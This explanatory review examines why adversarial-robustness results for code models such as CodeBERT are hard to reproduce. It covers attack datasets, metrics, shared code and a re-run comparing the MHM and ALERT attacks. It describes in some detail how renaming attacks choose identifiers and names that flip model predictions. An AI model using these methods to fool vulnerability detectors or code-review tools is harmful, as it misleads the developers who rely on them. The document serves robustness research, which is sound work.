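# Why studies of the adversarial robustness of code models are hard to reproduce and compare

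## Code models, attacks on them and what it means to reproduce a result

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes program code as input or produces it. Programmers use code models to look for security flaws, describe unfamiliar functions and, increasingly, write code. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a code model keeps giving correct answers after someone deliberately rewrites a program without changing what the program does. Researchers have measured it since about 2019 and have mostly found it weak. Renaming one variable is sometimes enough to make a model give a wrong answer. Their results are hard to compare. Two papers may report success rates of 50% and 20% for attacks on nominally the same model, and the difference may come from the attack, the data, the way each paper counts successes or the model itself, since each team usually trains its own copy.

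### Models and tasks

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning et al., 2025) sorts code models into three groups. The oldest are networks trained directly for one job, such as code2vec, which turns a piece of code into a fixed-length list of numbers. Next came pre-trained code models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, followed by general-purpose large language models such as GPT-4, whose training text includes books and scientific papers as well as code. Users give these general-purpose models a task in a written prompt.

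In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a large collection of unlabelled code, for instance by filling in blanked-out words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, labelled collection for one task. In an attack paper, "CodeBERT" therefore usually means a copy that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed the settings of a public benchmark, CodeXGLUE, but allowed longer inputs, and its model was slightly more accurate than the benchmark's own. So its attack ran against a model that nobody else had attacked.

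Most pre-trained code models are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and they come in three designs. An encoder-only transformer, such as CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, builds a representation of its input, which suits yes-or-no questions about a program. A decoder-only transformer, such as CodeGPT, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An encoder-decoder transformer, such as PLBART or CodeT5, builds a representation of its input and then generates text from it. According to *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), encoder-only models typically learn by restoring masked tokens and encoder-decoder models by repairing damaged stretches of text, while decoder-only models learn to continue a text.

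The design also affects how much work a task takes. *HGAdapter* (2025) notes that to summarize code, an encoder-only model needs an extra decoder trained on top, whereas a decoder-only model writes the summary directly. Practice has accordingly shifted toward decoder-only models, which *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for documenting code from prompts. Research on attacks, however, developed around the older encoder-only models. CodeBERT, one of these, was still the most studied pre-trained code model when Du, Wen and colleagues published *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023).

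Seven tasks recur in these studies:

- Vulnerability detection: decide whether a piece of code contains a security flaw.
- Clone detection: decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing.
- Authorship attribution: identify the programmer from habits of style.
- Code summarization: describe in ordinary language what a piece of code does.
- Method naming: predict a function's name from its body.
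- Code search: find the code that best matches a request in words.
- Code generation: write code to a description.

Wrong answers are easy to recognize in some tasks, such as detecting flaws, because a function either has a flaw or does not. But a code summary can be wrong by degrees, so somebody has to decide how inaccurate it must be to count as wrong.

### A renamed variable

Yang and colleagues give this example, a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty:

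```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

They had fine-tuned CodeBERT to separate vulnerable functions from clean ones, and the model classified this function correctly. Their attack then changed the name of the parameter:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

The same model now gave the wrong answer, although the two versions behave identically.

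This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The fine-tuned CodeBERT is the victim model, which an attack is meant to mislead. The word `buffer` is an identifier, a name the programmer chose for a variable, function or parameter. Renaming it is a semantic-preserving transformation, a rewrite meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Others turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop or insert code that never runs. The version with `queue` is an adversarial example, a program altered by such a transformation and chosen so that the victim model gives a wrong answer.

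Du and colleagues state the usual conditions on an adversarial example. The model f must predict the correct label y for the original program x and a wrong label for the altered program x′, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x) = y. The altered program must still obey the syntax of its language and produce the same output as the original for the same input.

Attacks must preserve a program's behaviour, which is hard to guarantee. Quiring, Maier and Rieck point out in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Attack designers therefore try to make each transformation safe in advance. Yang and colleagues, for example, rename only local variables, and only to names that occur nowhere else in the code. Such precautions work if the altered program is valid, meaning that it still compiles, behaves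 as before and keeps its correct label.

Many studies also require the altered program to look natural, like code a person would write. An older attack also fooled the model on the buffer function, but it did so by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which a code reviewer would reject. Yang and colleagues asked four experienced programmers to rate how natural such substitutions looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Names from their own attack averaged close to 4, while names from the older one averaged around 2. Requiring naturalness narrows the choice of names, so success rates with and without that requirement measure different things.

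### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model under attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can do little more than send inputs and receive predictions. For code models, white-box access mainly means access to the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and to the gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if its weights or input changed slightly.

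Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, showed how to turn gradients into variable names. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Their attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the program. It represents a variable's name as a vector v with a 1 in the position of that name and a 0 for every other name in the model's vocabulary. It then takes a step

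v′ = v − η ∇J(θ, c, y_bad)

where θ stands for the weights, c for the program, y_bad for the wrong answer that the attacker wants, J for the model's error if y_bad were correct, and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to v. The result is a score for every possible name. The attack picks the name with the highest score, renames the variable, checks the model's new prediction and repeats if necessary.

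In one example, code2vec predicted the name `sort` for a Java function that sorts an array, with 98.54% probability. After the attack renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability. Yefet and colleagues produced a specific wrong prediction they had chosen in up to 89% of cases (a targeted attack) and any wrong prediction in up to 94% (a non-targeted attack).

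A black-box attacker can't see the model's gradients, so it has to query the model and observe the output. Yang and colleagues replace every occurrence of a variable with a marker for "unknown" and record how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. Starting with the variables that cause the largest falls, the attack tries substitute names for each until the prediction changes. If it runs out of variables first, it switches to a slower search. Every trial uses a query, so papers set a query budget, which is the maximum number of predictions an attack may request from the model. An attack with a larger budget has more chances to succeed.

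The label "black-box" covers attackers with different levels of access, and some of them could also be labelled "white-box". *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) separates attackers who receive confidence scores from those who receive only the final answer, and so have much less information, but counts both as black-box. It also counts as black-box an attacker who builds a stand-in model, attacks it, and uses the resulting adversarial examples against the real victim. Yefet and colleagues call their method white-box, yet they allow the attacker to have access to "a similar model" instead of the victim.

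The standard score is the attack success rate. In its simplest form it is

attack success rate = programs for which the attack finds an adversarial example ÷ programs attacked.

Yang and colleagues report that renaming flipped their CodeBERT model's answer for 53.62% of the functions attacked in vulnerability detection, though papers differ on which programs they include in the denominator and on what counts as a flip. Interpreting this figure requires the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered programs. That was 63.76% on a question with two possible answers, so the model was far from reliable even before the attack.

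### From small networks to agents

Accounts of the field usually start with the work of Yefet and colleagues, as does the account of renaming attacks in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026). Quiring and colleagues had attacked a narrower target some months earlier, with a black-box search that cut the accuracy of two authorship attribution methods from over 88% to 1% on code by 204 programmers. In 2020 Bielik and Vechev treated the robustness of code models more formally. Yang and colleagues extended black-box renaming to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT in 2022, and a run of competing attacks on the same small models followed. By 2025 Asgari and colleagues had reviewed 45 papers that tested code models with semantic-preserving transformations. Attention has since shifted to large language models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution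 Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs before and after the variables were renamed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.24% on the original programs, but after renaming GPT-5.2 fell to about 76% and Gemini 3 Pro only to 98.37%. The newest tests concern agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rewrote whole codebases in ways copied from real software projects, and the agents' mean success at finding a vulnerability fell from 32.8% to 20.4%.

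So larger models still have this weakness, though its severity varies a great deal from model to model. The later figures measure the average effect of rewrites that nobody tuned against the model, whereas an attack success rate measures how often a search against the model finds at least one rewrite that works. Spiess and colleagues drew new names at random from popular Python projects. Zhu and colleagues applied rewrites without regard to where the vulnerability was, and one kind of rewrite raised the success of an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.7% to 26.7%. Comparing the fall of 23 points for GPT-5.2 with the attack success rate of 53.62% against CodeBERT therefore does not show which model is more robust.

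### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction reruns a study with its own code and data, while a replication tests the same claim with new code or new data. Yefet and colleagues published their code, data and trained models, so a second team could try to reproduce their 94% by running everything again. To attempt a replication, the team could write the attack from scratch, or collect other Java programs, and see whether code2vec is still so easy to mislead. A failed reproduction suggests an error or a missing detail in the original work. A failed replication may mean only that the result does not carry over to other programs, which is still useful to know.

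The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scholarly society that awards badges to computing papers for checked results, swapped its definitions of "reproduction" and "replication" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A "results replicated" badge from 2019 therefore certifies what ACM now calls reproduction. Current definitions also differ slightly between organizations. For a replication, ACM requires independently developed materials, while the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) requires new data.

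Much of what attack papers do falls somewhere in between. When Yang and colleagues needed the older renaming attack as a baseline, they had to extend it from C to Python and Java, and they chose a limit of 100 iterations because the original paper gave no standard value. The version in their comparison is therefore partly their own, though it keeps the original name.

The distinction is even harder to draw for studies that use commercial language models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models, though the studies were not specifically about robustness. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of them reproduced fully. Even with the original code and data, a second team may be querying a different model, because providers update their models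 without saying exactly what has changed. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Angermeir and colleagues conclude that such reruns fit neither definition, and they use the two words interchangeably.

### Four meanings of "private"

The National Academies note that proprietary and nonpublic data make it harder for others to confirm a result. In work on code models, "private" can mean four different things, and they do not all harm reproducibility in the same way.

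An unreleased dataset is one that the authors collected for a study but did not publish. Nobody else can reproduce the result, because they can't run the attack on the same programs. Another team can try the attack on different data, but if the success rate is 30% instead of 50%, they can't tell whether the programs or their version of the attack caused the difference. The authors can usually fix this by publishing the dataset.

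Proprietary code is code that a company has never made public. Researchers who study it seldom have the right to release it, so outsiders usually cannot rerun the experiment. But such a study can show whether findings from open-source projects hold for the code that companies run, which no public dataset can settle. Proprietary code is also less likely to have been part of a model's training data.

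A hidden test set is test data that a benchmark's operator deliberately withholds and uses to score models on request. This makes results easier to compare, because every model is tested on the same programs and no developer can train on them. However, outsiders cannot check the data for wrong labels or broken programs. They also cannot try a new attack unless the operator agrees to run it, because doing so requires access to the programs.

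When a commercial model's training data is undisclosed, a result can be hard to interpret even if everything else is public and a rerun gives exactly the same figure. If the training data included the test programs, an overlap known as data leakage, the model may answer some of the original questions from memory, which inflates its accuracy on the unmodified programs. Renaming the variables then disrupts both this recall and whatever understanding the model has, so the measured drop combines the two effects. GPT-5.2's drop on a published benchmark fits either explanation. Simple memorization is a poor explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect score after renaming, but outsiders cannot check either model's training data, and Spiess and colleagues could not even find out how large the two models are.

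## What literature reviews find about shared code, data and reporting

Two attack results are directly comparable if both studies attacked the same model on the same programs and scored the attack the same way. Otherwise, someone has to rerun one of the attacks, which requires its code and data. Counts from several literature reviews suggest that most pairs of papers share no dataset, and that only about half of the attack papers include a working link to code.

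### How two reviews selected their papers

The most detailed counts come from a review of 45 papers by Asgari and colleagues. They searched four publishers' databases for papers that combined a term for code models with a term such as "adversarial", "obfuscation" or "metamorphic". (Metamorphic testing checks that a harmless change to the input leaves the output as it should be.) They checked the 455 results by hand and kept 25. A similar search on Google Scholar returned thousands of results, from which they picked another 20 papers. Both searches end on 10 September 2024.

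Almost half of the sample was selected manually, in a way that another team could not repeat exactly. Choosing search terms is particularly hard in this field because authors describe the same kind of test as an adversarial attack, a counterfactual example or obfuscation. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed papers for this reason.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, searched more widely. They ran 407 keyword combinations through six databases and found 12,142 papers after removing duplicates. Their filters left 60, and following citations added eight more. The search ends in August 2024. The 68 papers include work on defences and on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger causes a wrong answer. Forty concern adversarial attacks, 33 of them black-box and seven white-box.

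### Few datasets, but little overlap

CodeSearchNet appears in 12 of the papers sampled by Asgari and colleagues, java-small in seven, Online Judge in six, and BigCloneBench and Devign in five each. The table lists these datasets alongside the counts from Chen and colleagues. It groups java-small with its two larger versions and combines two versions of Google Code Jam.

| Dataset | Programs | Asgari and colleagues (45 papers) | Chen and colleagues (68 papers) |
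|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | open-source functions in six languages | 12 | 12 |
| java-small, java-med, java-large | open-source Java | 11 | 5 |
| Online Judge | C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems | 6 | 5 |
| Google Code Jam | contest solutions in several languages | 6 | 8 |
| BigCloneBench | pairs of Java fragments | 5 | 9 |
| Devign | C functions, marked as vulnerable or not | 5 | 3 |

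Asgari and colleagues conclude that the field relies on a few datasets. That is true of their list as a whole, but more than four in five pairs of the 45 papers they reviewed share no dataset. The most popular dataset, CodeSearchNet, appears in 12 papers, so both papers use it in 66 of the 990 possible pairs, or one in 15. Fifteen datasets appear in more than one paper, and adding up the pairs for all of them gives at most 170 pairs that share a dataset.

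Two papers that name the same dataset may have used different programs. Of the 12 studies that Chen and colleagues list under CodeSearchNet, five used only the Python part and one used only the Java part. Google Code Jam varies even more. Chen and colleagues describe a C++ version with 1,632 files by 204 programmers, the same number of programmers as in Quiring and colleagues' attack on authorship attribution. Yang and colleagues used Python files in their attack on the same task. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists a Python version with 660 files by 70 programmers. Picking the right author out of 70 is normally easier than picking one out of 204, so models trained on the two versions differ even before they are attacked.

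The counts of dataset use are approximate. CodeXGLUE, the public benchmark that Yang and colleagues followed, includes Devign and BigCloneBench among its datasets, so a reviewer can record the same functions under the benchmark's name or the dataset's. Asgari and colleagues list Yang and colleagues' study under Devign, while Chen and colleagues do not. Asgari and colleagues also report three papers using Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, in one table but only one paper in another table.

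Neither review counts unreleased datasets. Asgari and colleagues found 26 datasets in total, so about 11 appear in only one paper each. Some of those are public, but Asgari and colleagues do not report how many.

### Languages and tasks

Java appears in 33 of the 45 papers, Python in 19, C in 14 and C++ in 10. JavaScript appears in only five, although Asgari and colleagues cite a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which programmers used JavaScript and Python most. Their combined figure of 24 studies for C and C++ counts nine papers twice, so the correct number is 15.

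The most common tasks are clone detection and method naming, with 13 papers each (29%), followed by authorship attribution and code summarization, with eight each (18%). Code repair has two papers, and code generation is not listed. The categories follow the papers' own labels, so very similar papers can fall into different categories. Of the five papers that use Devign, two appear under "defect detection", one under "vulnerability detection" and one under both. If merged, these two categories would have 11 papers and rank third.

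Each dataset tends to cover one task in one language, so the effects of task and language are hard to separate. Of the 98 papers on vulnerability detectors that Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi (2025) reviewed in *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*, 91 dealt with C or C++. BigCloneBench, the usual dataset for clone detection, is in Java. Yang and colleagues therefore attacked vulnerability detection in C, clone detection in Java and authorship attribution in Python. If an attack succeeds more often on one task than on another, the cause could be the task, the language or the particular programs.

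### Model designs

Asgari and colleagues report that 62.2% of the papers test encoder-only models, 42.2% encoder-decoder models and 26.7% decoder-only models. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers test several models. Each group is broader than the transformer design of the same name. The encoder-only group, for example, includes code2vec and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. The last column below counts only pre-trained transformers that at least two papers tested.

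| Group | Share of the 45 papers | Papers testing a pre-trained transformer of this design |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | 62.2% | 16 (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT) |
| Encoder-decoder | 42.2% | 6 (CodeT5, PLBART) |
| Decoder-only | 26.7% | 5 (GPT-type models, CodeLlama) |

The decoder-only figure is the most misleading of the three. Only five of its 12 papers studied the design that programmers now mostly use. Another five were counted because they tested ASTNN, a network that classifies code from its syntax tree, and two because they tested older program-repair models. Codex, StarCoder and six other models or assistants appear in one paper each.

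Studies overlap more on encoder-only models. Eleven papers tested both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, though each team usually fine-tuned its own copies. CodeBERT is also the most studied model in the review by Chen and colleagues, with 24 studies, compared with one for GPT-4.

Both searches ended before the release of GPT-5.2 and the other recent models that Spiess and colleagues tested, so the counts cover the period when CodeBERT dominated. The 2026 review by Pan and colleagues still draws mainly on work from that period. Its table of evasion attacks, which target a model after training, has 17 entries. Seven include CodeBERT among the victim models, and none includes a GPT-type model. The review also lists familiar datasets, including CodeSearchNet, BigCloneBench and Devign.

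### Transformations and scores

Renaming identifiers is the closest the field has to a standard attack. Asgari and colleagues found it in 86.5% of the papers, compared with 64.5% for inserting code that never runs. But they distinguish 15 kinds of renaming. One replaces a name with a similar word, another with a generic name such as `var1`, and a third with random characters such as `Bq41wD71`. A model may perform well under one and badly under another, so a claim that it is "robust to renaming" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the method. Asgari and colleagues name three studies that do not explicitly describe how they applied their transformations.

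Metrics vary even more. The 45 papers use over 60 metric labels, many of which appear in only one or two papers. Some labels are synonyms, and similar labels can refer to different quantities. Chen and colleagues, for example, list both an "attack success rate" and a "success rate". The second multiplies the relative loss in a text-similarity score by the share of altered programs that compile.

The most common metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). In the review's text, 12 of 45 papers (26.6%) use F1, but the table lists 16 (35.56%). The table is probably right, because the text also ranks F1 ahead of accuracy, which 28.89% of the papers use. The 12 papers match the table's row for attack success rate, so the figure in the text may have been copied from the wrong row.

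If only 12 of the 45 papers report an attack success rate in any form, most of the sample cannot be compared on the score that attack papers treat as standard. Many of the others report accuracy or F1 before and after the change. Two accuracy figures alone are not enough to work out an attack success rate, because the model's predictions may go from wrong to right on some programs and from right to wrong on others.

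Asgari and colleagues also found that papers rarely report confidence intervals, which show how far a score could vary by chance, or test whether differences are statistically significant, though they don't give counts for either. Leaving these out matters most when the test set is small. The Python version of Google Code Jam, for example, has 132 test files. If an attack succeeded on half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 41% to 59%. The number of usable files is usually even smaller, because an attack can only be tested on files the model originally got right.

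### Links to code

Missing overlap would matter less if researchers could easily rerun each other's attacks. None of the seven research questions in the review by Asgari and colleagues concerns released code, but Chen and colleagues checked the code links in the papers they reviewed and listed the repositories that were public and had valid links. They give no total, but the list has 40 entries for the 68 papers. It covers 21 of the 40 papers on adversarial attacks. The list does not show whether the other papers never gave a link or gave one that had stopped working.

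Chen and colleagues present this as a check on reproducibility, but they do not report running any of the code. A working link may lead to an incomplete program or to the wrong project. Their list gives the same malware repository for two different papers, one of which is about making models generate vulnerable code. Their table of datasets links to Defects4J for Devign and lists Devign's language as Java, although Devign consists of C functions.

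Shared material often falls short in this way, as Angermeir and colleagues found with most of the studies they tried to repeat. Code that runs lets others check a result, but it doesn't show that the result is valid. Even when an attack's code is public and well organized, its high success rate may come from altered programs that no longer compile. An attack may also be sound without public code.

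### Audits of vulnerability detectors

Researchers have examined the release of vulnerability detectors more closely than the release of attacks. Shimmi and colleagues found data or models for around half of the 98 papers they reviewed, which date from 2018 to 2023. They caution that availability does not guarantee reproducibility. Their figure may also be too high because they excluded the worst-documented papers, those that left out basic information such as the dataset, programming language or method. Chen and colleagues' share of working links may be too high for the same reason, since they only included papers that described the technique and experiments in detail.

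Nong, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Open Science in Software Engineering*, went beyond looking for links. They examined 55 papers on deep-learning vulnerability detectors and assessed four things:

- availability: whether the authors had released the tool;
- executability: whether the tool would run;
- reproducibility: how far the F1 score from a rerun differed from the published one;
- replicability: whether the result held up in a new test.

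According to Shimmi and colleagues' account of the audit, only 14 of the 55 papers (25.5%) came with a released tool. For the other 41, an outsider would have to rebuild the detector before starting the remaining three checks.

The two teams chose their papers differently, and Shimmi and colleagues counted data as well as models, so the gap between 25.5% and their 50% does not necessarily mean that sharing improved. A paper that used a public dataset but kept its detector private could meet one team's criterion but not the other's.

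These audits cover vulnerability detectors, not attacks, so their percentages do not estimate how many attacks others could rerun. The findings still matter indirectly for attack research, because the victim model in an attack on vulnerability detection is a detector. If its developers never released it, the attacker has to build a substitute, and the measured success rate applies only to that substitute.

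*On the Replicability and Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Software Engineering* (2020) reported that only 10.8% of deep-learning studies in software engineering addressed even one research question about replicability or reproducibility. According to *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), few studies have examined whether vulnerability detectors built on large language models are reproducible, and none had done so for detectors that use retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant material from a database along with the code. The study therefore reran Vul-RAG, one of the most cited of these detectors.

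## What happened when published attacks were run again under one protocol

Du and colleagues ran published attacks on the same code models and the same programs. One of them was ALERT, the attack by Yang and colleagues that renamed `buffer` to `queue`. The ALERT paper reports higher success rates for ALERT than for MHM, the older attack that renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. In the re-run, however, MHM succeeded on 57.83% of programs on average and ALERT on 20.32%. Much of the difference comes from where the two attacks get their new names.

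### How four attacks choose names

MHM, ALERT, WIR-Random and ACCENT are black-box attacks that rename identifiers. They differ in which identifier they rename first, where they find the new name and when they stop.

MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, relies largely on chance. In each round it picks a local variable, draws possible new names at random from a large fixed collection and uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method, to decide whether to accept a replacement. It accepts replacements that make the model less confident in the correct answer, and sometimes accepts one that makes the model more confident, which keeps the search from getting stuck. MHM tries 30 names per round, so with a limit of 100 rounds it can send the model about 3,000 queries for a single program.

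ALERT uses the pre-trained model underlying the victim model to find names that fit the surrounding code. It splits a variable's name into tokens, has the pre-trained model predict each token as if it were a blank, and assembles the predictions into new names. It then compares the model's internal representations of each new name and the old one by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. ALERT generates 60 candidates for each place where the variable occurs and keeps the 30 most similar.

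To decide which variable to rename first, ALERT computes an importance score for each variable v:

importance(v) = Σᵢ ( M(c)[y] − M(cᵢ)[y] )

M(c)[y] is the victim model's confidence in the correct answer y for the program c, and cᵢ is the same program with the i-th occurrence of v replaced by a marker for "unknown". The sum covers all occurrences, so a frequent variable can rank high even if no single occurrence affects the confidence much. If none of a variable's candidate names changes the prediction, ALERT keeps the one that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next variable.

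This greedy stage never returns to a variable, so it can miss combinations of names that would have worked. If it fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of renaming plans. In each round, it produces 64 new plans, either by joining parts of two existing plans (with probability 0.7) or by changing one name in a plan at random (0.3). It keeps the plans that lower the model's confidence most. The limit is five rounds per variable, with a minimum of ten in total.

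WIR-Random ranks identifiers as ALERT does, by how much the model's confidence drops when each one is hidden (WIR stands for "word importance rank"). It then draws the new names at random, as MHM does. It goes through the ranking once and has no genetic stage.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACCENT to attack models that summarize code. ACCENT collects the identifiers, including function names, from all programs in the dataset. For each identifier in the program under attack, it finds the five collected identifiers that programmers use in the most similar contexts. It tries each of the five and keeps the one that most reduces the summary's BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the summary shares with a reference summary. It then ranks the program's identifiers by this reduction, weighted by how closely each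 one relates to the program as a whole, and renames the top two or three.

Zhou and colleagues give a good reason for requiring new names to be similar in meaning to the originals. If an attack renames `avg_velocity(distance, time)` to `density(mass, volume)`, the function still divides one number by the other, but the names now describe a different calculation, so a model that changes its summary has not made a mistake.

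| Attack | Source of new names | Order of renaming | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random draw from a fixed collection | no ranking | prediction changes, or 100 rounds |
| ALERT | predictions of a pre-trained model, filtered for similarity | by importance score | prediction changes, or both stages run out |
| WIR-Random | random draw | by loss of confidence | prediction changes, or no identifiers are left |
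| ACCENT | similar identifiers from the whole dataset | by effect on the output, weighted by relevance | two or three identifiers renamed |

### The re-run

Du and colleagues started from 12 published attacks. They kept only black-box attacks, because an attacker can seldom see a deployed model's weights. They also dropped one attack that inserts fake library calls into whole classes, because their test programs were single functions. They could directly reproduce four of the remaining eight: MHM, ALERT, WIR-Random and ACCENT.

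The other four attacks rewrite statements. Their rewrites overlap, so Du and colleagues merged the common ones into a composite attack called StyleTransfer. It uses eight kinds of rewrite, including adding a log statement, swapping two independent statements and turning a `switch` into a series of `if` statements. It generates up to 500 altered versions of each program and tries them on the model. The four original attacks, half of those eligible, therefore have no results of their own. Du and colleagues do not say whether the code for these attacks was missing, broken or just hard to adapt.

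The victims were one model of each transformer design: CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. Du and colleagues fine-tuned each model for three tasks:

- clone detection on the version of BigCloneBench that Yang and colleagues had filtered for ALERT;
- vulnerability detection on the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite for security tools;
- code summarization on the Java part of CodeSearchNet.

For each task, they took 4,000 target programs and skipped any the model already got wrong. For the renaming attacks, they also skipped programs without identifiers. In total, they attacked more than 150,000 targets with over 100 million queries.

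Some of the attacks were also adjusted to make the comparison fairer. ACCENT was given 30 candidates per identifier instead of five and could rename any number of identifiers. WIR-Random also got 30 candidates, the same number as MHM and ALERT. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and task.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per program | Minutes per program |
|---|---|---|---|
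| MHM | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4.39 |
| WIR-Random | 38.77% | 213 | 0.52 |
| ACCENT | 36.40% | 160 | 2.75 |
| ALERT | 20.32% | 1,946 | 4.31 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.12% | 446 | 14.72 |

MHM had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations, and ACCENT had the highest in the other two, both against PLBART. The ranking of WIR-Random and ACCENT depends on the mix of tasks. Without code summarization, where success rates were much higher overall, ACCENT would average 31.3% and WIR-Random 25.7%.

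The averages provide little support for Du and colleagues' conclusion that attacks with higher success rates generally need more queries. ALERT used the most queries but ranked fourth in success rate, while WIR-Random ranked second with about an eighth of MHM's queries. Within a single attack, a higher success rate can reduce the number of queries, because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds and uses its full query budget only on programs where it fails.

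The trade-off between success rate and naturalness is clearer. Du and colleagues measured naturalness automatically in four ways: the share of identifiers changed, the share of all tokens changed, the number of characters edited, and the similarity between CodeBERT's representations of the original and altered programs. ALERT did best on average on three of these measures, and ACCENT did best on the share of tokens changed. MHM and WIR-Random had high success rates but altered programs the most, so a programmer would be more likely to notice the names they introduced, although the study did not test this with programmers.

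Du and colleagues suspect that random names work well because they produce programs unlike those the model saw in training. They did not test this, but comparing WIR-Random with ALERT comes close to isolating the effect of the names. Both attacks rank identifiers by importance and try up to 30 names for each. WIR-Random picks the names at random, whereas ALERT uses only natural ones and moves on to a genetic stage if those fail. WIR-Random still succeeded more often in all nine combinations, with about a ninth of the queries. Restricting the choice of names evidently lowers ALERT's success rate far more than the genetic stage raises it.

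MHM's lead over WIR-Random is harder to interpret. Both use random names, but MHM sent more than seven times as many queries. Du and colleagues equalized the number of candidates per identifier but not the total query budget, so MHM's lead may come from a better search method or only from the extra queries.

### Why ALERT beat MHM in one paper and lost in another

In its own paper, ALERT beats MHM-NS on CodeBERT by 17.96 percentage points in vulnerability detection, 7.74 in clone detection and 16.51 in authorship attribution. MHM-NS is a variant that Yang and colleagues built by making MHM draw from ALERT's pool of natural substitutes. They explain this in their introduction and label the variant correctly in their results table, but call it just "MHM" in the sentence that sums up the results. They include the original MHM only in their user study of naturalness, and never measure whether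 ALERT succeeds more often than it does.

When both attacks used the same names, which is a sensible way to compare search methods, ALERT's search did better than MHM's on all three tasks and both models. Du and colleagues compared the complete attacks, each with its own source of names, and MHM did better in every comparison. The two results are compatible. An attacker who needs names that will pass a code review has reason to prefer ALERT, but MHM is the better choice for one who only wants to change the prediction.

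The absolute numbers for CodeBERT are more puzzling:

| | Yang and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection: data | filtered BigCloneBench (Java) | filtered BigCloneBench (Java) |
| Clone detection: ALERT | 27.79% | 14.48% |
| Clone detection: MHM | 20.05% (natural names only) | 47.13% |
| Vulnerability detection: data | Devign (C) | OWASP Benchmark (Java) |
| Vulnerability detection: ALERT | 53.62% | 4.23% |
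| Vulnerability detection: MHM | 35.66% (natural names only) | 57.12% |

For vulnerability detection, the drop from 53.62% to 4.23% provides almost no evidence about whether ALERT is reproducible, because the programs, the programming language and the victim model's accuracy all changed. Before any attack, CodeBERT classified 63.76% of the Devign functions correctly, but 98.70% of the OWASP programs.

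Clone detection is the better test because both teams used the same filtered data, with 90,102 training examples and 4,000 test examples, and attacked only examples that the model had classified correctly. Du and colleagues adapted the original code, kept ALERT's 30 candidates and used the same formula for the number of genetic rounds. Yet ALERT's success rate fell by almost half from the original 27.79%. The complete attack did worse in the re-run than its greedy first stage alone had done in the original paper (23.20%). Chance in the choice of test programs cannot explain the drop, because with almost 3,900 correctly classified examples, the original rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

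One known difference is that each team fine-tuned its own copy of CodeBERT. The two copies seem about equally accurate on unaltered programs (Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.97% and Du and colleagues an F1 score of 96.32%), but equally accurate models can differ in robustness. In the ALERT paper, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point on this task, but ALERT succeeded on 27.79% of programs against one and 7.96% against the other. Two copies of CodeBERT could also differ in robustness, though probably by less.

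In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) re-ran ALERT on the trained models that Yang and colleagues had released, instead of training new ones. For clone detection on CodeBERT, they report a success rate of 27.3%, compared with the original 27.79%. Across all six combinations of task and model, their figures are within about two percentage points of the original ones. This, too, suggests that ALERT's published results are reproducible if the victim model stays the same. The check was not fully independent, since the two papers share two authors.

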